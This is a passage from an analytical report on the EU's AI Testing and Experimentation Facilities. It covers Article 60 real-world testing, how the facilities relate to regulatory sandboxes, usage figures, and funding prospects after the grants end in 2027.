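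Article 60 governs tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The provider must submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority and obtain its approval, although in some countries the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The provider must also register the test, which can last six months and be extended by up to six more. Staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. Participants must give informed consent, except in some law-enforcement tests. It isn't obvious how a company would get consent from everyone who cycles through a junction, or which passers-by count as participants.

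A provider that contracts with a CitCom.ai site still needs the approval, although the site may know the local authority and have experience in preparing test plans. In a sandbox, the test plan becomes part of the plan that the provider agrees with the authority, which should avoid some duplication.

The hospital software could come under Article 60 too. The 2026 amendments extended the article to medical devices and most other products in Annex I from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. If the hospital moved from stored scans to live patients before the software was on sale, the company would have to follow Article 60 as well as the rules on clinical studies.

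### The crash-test comparison

In their 2023 launch release, published by FBK, the projects described the TEFs as "filters and safeguards between technology providers and society" and compared them with Euro NCAP's crash tests. They also wanted "to hit the throttle and the brake pedal optimally at the same time". But the TEFs have little power to hold a product back. The provider decides whether to have a test, which version of the product to submit and when to stop, and it negotiates the test plan. If the result is bad, the provider can still go ahead with a product that is not high-risk, while the decision on a high-risk product rests with the provider, a notified body or a public authority.

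TEF tests are voluntary, and carmakers do not need a Euro NCAP rating to sell a car in the EU either. The comparison fails because Euro NCAP uses common test procedures and publishes star ratings, including poor ones, that buyers can compare, while TEFs agree tests with individual customers and publish no such ratings. Two weeding robots could both do well at agrifoodTEF after working in different fields, at different speeds and with different pass marks, so a farmer could not tell which one was better.

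The release also predicted that regulators would use the tests and that policymakers would learn from them. This is more realistic, especially where a sandbox authority supervises the test, but it depends on companies agreeing to share results they may prefer to keep private.

Early testing can be worthwhile even without a power to block products, because a small company can fix faults more cheaply before the notified body begins its work. The Danish tests of the Sprout pipe robot led to a redesign, and RISE gave Gimic a list of what it still had to do under the Act. Such help can greatly benefit companies that want to comply, but testing is voluntary, so careless companies can avoid it.

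Figures on how much time this saves are hard to find for TEFs. The Future of Life Institute cites the sandbox run by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), where companies that completed testing received 6.6 times more investment than their peers and authorisation took 40% less time than usual. Some of the difference probably reflects which companies were admitted and finished. The FCA also grants authorisation, which no TEF can do, so the figures are weak evidence about TEFs.

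### How TEFs and sandboxes work together

*AI regulatory sandboxes*, from the Commission's European Digital Innovation Hubs Network, describes TEFs as concentrating on technical questions and sandboxes on legal ones. In practice the two overlap, because an authority needs technical evidence to judge whether a system is robust enough, and an engineer needs to know which legal requirement a test is meant to address.

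The Commission's November 2026 rules encourage authorities to offer testing infrastructure or refer participants to it. The recitals, as published by Europalov, call for authorities to cooperate with TEFs where appropriate and allow for supervised sandbox projects at existing facilities. When choosing participants, authorities can also consider whether a company has nowhere to test. For example, a start-up with traffic software could enter a national sandbox, run its trials at a CitCom.ai site and have the authority record the results in the exit report.

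SMEs can join a sandbox free of charge except for exceptional costs, which the authority must announce in advance. The TEF sets its own prices, so the start-up may still have to pay for a test and should ask about the price beforehand.

Quality may also vary between countries. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warned in April that some authorities might get more resources than others, and that providers might seek out less stringent sandboxes. The November rules address this with common selection criteria and templates, and aim for countries to recognise each other's results. They also encourage joint sandboxes that share infrastructure. TEFs could help, because an authority in a small country could use a foreign node's equipment and expertise instead of building its own.

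Several projects are trying to make this cooperation routine. EU Regulatory Sandboxes for AI (EUSAiR), a two-year project funded by the Digital Europe Programme, works with the AI Office to develop common frameworks for sandboxes and improve the authorities' legal and technical skills. According to the Future of Life Institute, it also aims to lower compliance costs for small companies. CitCom.ai has a sandbox portal and has supported a framework for technical assessments in sandboxes. Under Article 58, sandboxes are expected to help develop tools for measuring accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A shared method would be useful because if each authority measured these differently, a notified body in another country would find it hard to judge how far it could rely on an exit report.

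## How much the facilities are used and what happens when the grants end

Several hundred organisations have used the TEFs, and use seems to have grown quickly in 2025. Almost all the published figures measure success by customers' purchases of tests, rather than by whether the tested products reach the market, become safer or comply better with the law. The grants that keep prices low run out at the end of 2027, and those running the projects are still discussing how to replace them.

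### Services delivered

The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (December 2025), a staff working document, reports that the four facilities had supported 311 users, including 53 SMEs, by the end of 2024. In a shorter report published with it, the Commission says only that the TEFs have been set up, while it credits the EDIHs with 29,000 services to more than 54,600 companies. The working document shows that this EDIH figure includes an estimate of about 38,700 organisations at networking events, so the contrast is smaller than it looks.

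The projects have published newer figures. TEF-Health has live totals on its web page *Impact*, agrifoodTEF has figures in its *Overall digital service catalogue* (2026), and CitCom.ai's figures are in Schaj and Coelho's presentation *Citcom and the case for AI Testing Facilities* (2026).

| Facility | What the figure counts | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | users supported | 311 | end of 2024 |
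| TEF-Health | services under a signed contract | 158, for 100 organisations | live total, undated |
| agrifoodTEF | services negotiated with customers | more than 450 | December 2025 |
| CitCom.ai | experiments | more than 180 | February 2026 |

FBK Magazine's *X-TEF* (2025) reports that FBK had provided its first AI-MATTERS services, in areas such as process optimisation and predictive analysis, but gives no number.

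These figures cannot be added up to give a total for the network, because a customer may negotiate a service and then not go ahead, some of TEF-Health's contracts may cover tests that are still running, and one company can buy several services. But they suggest that the Commission's count is out of date, since it stops nine months after the projects announced they were open, and agrifoodTEF describes 2025 as the year its deliveries took off.

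Use of agrifoodTEF is still well below its target. According to the European Commission, the project ultimately aims to help more than 5,000 innovators, at least 75% of them SMEs. Even if all 450 services went ahead and each had a different customer, the project would have reached about 9% of the 5,000 after three of its five years.

The share of SMEs is less certain. They make up 17% of users in the Commission's count, but 95% of the TEF-Health customers whose size was recorded. Perhaps the Commission used a broader definition of a user, or the mix of customers changed after 2024. The difference matters because the subsidy is largely meant for SMEs.

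### What CitCom.ai's customers asked for

Researchers who studied CitCom.ai at an early stage identified seven categories of service. They linked these to three older ways of trying out technology: testbeds, which provide equipment for technical tests; living labs, where developers work with the people who will use a product; and regulatory sandboxes. They then examined which services companies had used in 26 experiments.

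Testbed services clearly dominated, followed by the three categories linked to living labs and then the one linked to sandboxes. The researchers attribute the sandbox category's last place to sandboxes still being under development, which is plausible because the AI Act's rules were still to come when they wrote.

The ranking may have changed since then, because CitCom.ai has now run about seven times as many experiments. The study covered only 26 cases, so a few more could have changed the order of the less popular categories. Companies can only use what a site offers, so low use of a service does not prove that nobody wants it. The study is good evidence that early customers came mainly for technical tests, but it did not measure whether the tests improved their products.

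### Products that reach the market

The Commission's target is 100 cases by 2030 in which organisations decide to integrate AI into their products, processes or services. It had no data on such uptake at the end of 2024, yet it rated uptake as on track or ahead of schedule, possibly only because no milestone was due yet. Another target, of 1,600 users by 2030, counts users of data spaces and algorithm libraries as well as TEFs, so the Commission could meet it without many more companies using a TEF.

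TEF-Health reports that a product gains an average of 0.9 technology readiness levels per service. That is almost a full step, such as the one from a prototype in a model ward to a prototype in a working hospital. The service may not account for all of this gain, because a company that pays for a test is usually developing its product in other ways at the same time, and TEF-Health does not compare its customers with similar companies that went without a test. A product can also reach level 8 without ever finding a buyer.

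The surveys in the European Commission's shorter report are little help in assessing the TEFs. About 61% of users agreed that the services were more affordable than the alternatives, and 54% that they were unique in the EU. But these results pool the TEFs with supercomputers, training courses and EDIHs, so they may mostly reflect opinions of the other services. According to the report, 38% of beneficiaries launched innovative products or services, but beneficiaries are the organisations that receive Digital Europe grants. In a TEF, these are the hospitals and institutes that run the tests rather than the companies that buy them.

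### Safer and more compliant products

The European Commission had no systematic data on how TEF users benefited but gave one example. Median Technologies, a French company, uses AI to analyse medical images for cancer diagnosis and treatment. LNE reviewed the documents on how the company develops and evaluates its software, including its risk analysis, and found gaps in them. According to the Commission, the review helped the company progress towards certification.

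Simmonds, Zeqo and colleagues (2026), the consultants whose research informed the evaluation, describe the same work more cautiously in *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme*, as a first review that helped LNE prepare questions for its meetings with the developers. Finding gaps in the paperwork is useful to a company that will soon face a notified body. However, neither account mentions a certificate or a change in the software's error rate.

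The evaluation attributes the general lack of data on users to data protection rules and to the absence of any formal duty on grant recipients to track what happens to users. The Commission could add this duty to future grants. A node could ask each customer, a year or two after the test, whether the product was on sale, which faults the test had uncovered and whether a notified body had accepted the report. Confidentiality need not prevent nodes from publishing the totals. TEF-Health already shows its customers' countries in broad bands so that nobody can identify a company from the figures.

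The European Court of Auditors criticised the facilities' slow start in 2024, and the Commission replied that the benefits would appear over the following months and years. The Commission's evaluation only runs to the end of 2024, which is too early to show whether they did.

### Why fees are unlikely to replace the grants

CitCom.ai's five-year term ends in December 2027, according to *AI for Smart cities* (Lhoas, 2024), and the other three projects started at the same time. Simmonds and colleagues list the TEFs' "long-term viability beyond initial funding" among the assumptions behind the facilities' expected benefits. If the TEFs don't remain viable, many of those benefits may not arrive.

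The hospitals, farms and universities where the tests take place would stay open after the grants end, since the money went mainly into upgrading existing sites. The discounts, the shared catalogues and the staff who match companies with sites are more at risk.

A rough calculation shows how hard it would be for a facility to cover its costs from fees alone. A facility with €60 million for five years averages €12 million a year. Suppose, using invented figures for illustration, that it needs only half of that now that it has bought its equipment, and that it charges an average of €20,000 per test. It would have to sell 300 tests a year at full price. TEF-Health has signed 158 contracts in total, mostly with SMEs that get a large discount or, in some calls, pay nothing. A company that paid €5,000 for a discounted test might not come back at €20,000.

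Nodes could look for larger customers, who already pay full price. That would bring in more money per test but turn the TEFs away from the small companies that have the most trouble finding somewhere to test.

Simmonds and colleagues found that differing overheads and State aid rules already made it hard to set prices SMEs can afford, especially for customers from another country. This may be one reason only 23 of TEF-Health's 158 contracts were cross-border. Language, travel and familiarity with local hospitals probably matter too. The low number weakens the case for paying for a European network instead of separate national sites.

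More customers would help the facilities, which could find them through the EDIHs. At a webinar in 2026, the EDIH Network presented a scheme in which hospitals describe a problem, companies propose solutions, and hospital staff assess them. The health hub DigiHealthPT runs it with TEF-Health. In the second round, nine hospitals set 17 challenges and received 18 applications. Starting from a hospital's needs should improve the chances of a sale, but about one application per challenge leaves the hospitals little choice. Speakers also said it was difficult to tell when a company was mature enough for a full TEF test.

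### Who might pay after 2027

The projects want to combine European and national money. They discussed this in Milan on 1 October 2025, at a session moderated by agrifoodTEF's coordinator, Raffaele Giaffreda. FBK Magazine reports that participants called for coordination between the two sources to keep the TEFs financially sustainable, but it mentions no amounts or pledges. Lucilla Sioli, director of the EU AI Office, told the meeting that the TEFs had "a very important role to play" in the global competition over AI.

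According to the European Commission, the Netherlands, Denmark and Austria have structured schemes for co-funding Digital Europe projects, while many countries have none. If the TEFs had to rely on national money alone, some nodes would probably continue and others would stop, and companies could lose access to equipment that only one node has.

Combining EU funds has also become harder since the TEFs began. The Commission no longer provides for joint funding from Digital Europe and the Recovery and Resilience Facility, because the two programmes' rules on separating costs proved almost impossible to reconcile. Projects can still use the European Regional Development Fund, but they then have to deal with another authority and another set of rules.

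The Commission's main answer to the end of the grants is the next EU budget. In July 2025 it proposed a European Competitiveness Fund, part of which would support digital technology from research through to deployment. The fund would have a single rulebook and let projects combine its money with contributions from other EU programmes. It would also use loans and equity to attract private investors. Loans and equity suit growing companies better than test sites with little income from fees, so the TEFs would probably still need grants. The Commission's summary of the proposal does not mention the TEFs.

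The facilities may also face a funding gap, because the next EU budget begins in 2028, just as the current grants end. The first TEF projects started more than ten months after the call for proposals opened. If a new call opened in early 2028 and took as long, the facilities would spend most of that year without EU grants, and experienced staff might leave.

Simmonds and colleagues recommend incentives for SMEs to use EU-funded infrastructure, and suggest vouchers for cross-border access. A small company could spend a voucher at whichever site suited it best, so sites would have to attract customers to receive the money. Companies' choices would show which services they value. Vouchers would not cover a specialised site's costs between customers, so they would work best alongside a smaller basic grant.

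The four projects put long-term sustainability on the agenda of their next joint meeting, scheduled for 18 November 2026 in Brussels, the day after the Commission's Apply AI Summit. CoordinaTEF's *xTEF "From Testing to Market"* listed three sessions, on the TEFs as catalysts for innovation, users' stories and the Commission's AI strategy, but none had funding in its title. In October, CoordinaTEF's *Europe’s AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities at the European AI Innovation Month* also announced discussions on linking tests more closely with investment. The meeting could produce proposals, but the Member States and the European Parliament decide the EU budget.

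### Adding generative AI

Before 2028, the TEFs may get new money for testing generative AI. The Digital Europe work programme for 2025 to 2027 has a topic called "Testing genAI4EU applications at scale and under real-world conditions". The European Commission (2026) lists this topic as part of implementing the Apply AI Strategy, its October 2025 plan to speed up the use of AI in important sectors.

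Generative AI will require different tests. A tool that drafted letters for patients leaving hospital, for example, might write a different letter each time it was given the same record, and a well-written letter could still contain the wrong dose. Testers could run 200 made-up records through it five times each and have doctors check all 1,000 letters.

If ten letters contained a wrong dose, the error rate would be 1%, but the pattern of errors would matter as much as the rate. If all ten came from two records, they would point to a specific weakness, such as confusion between two similar drug names, which the developer could try to fix. Errors spread across ten records would be harder to predict, and doctors would have to check every letter carefully. The results would also apply only to the version of the underlying model that was tested, and the supplier may update it.

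If Digital Europe again pays only half the costs, partners will need national or private money for the generative AI tests while also looking for ways to keep their existing services going.
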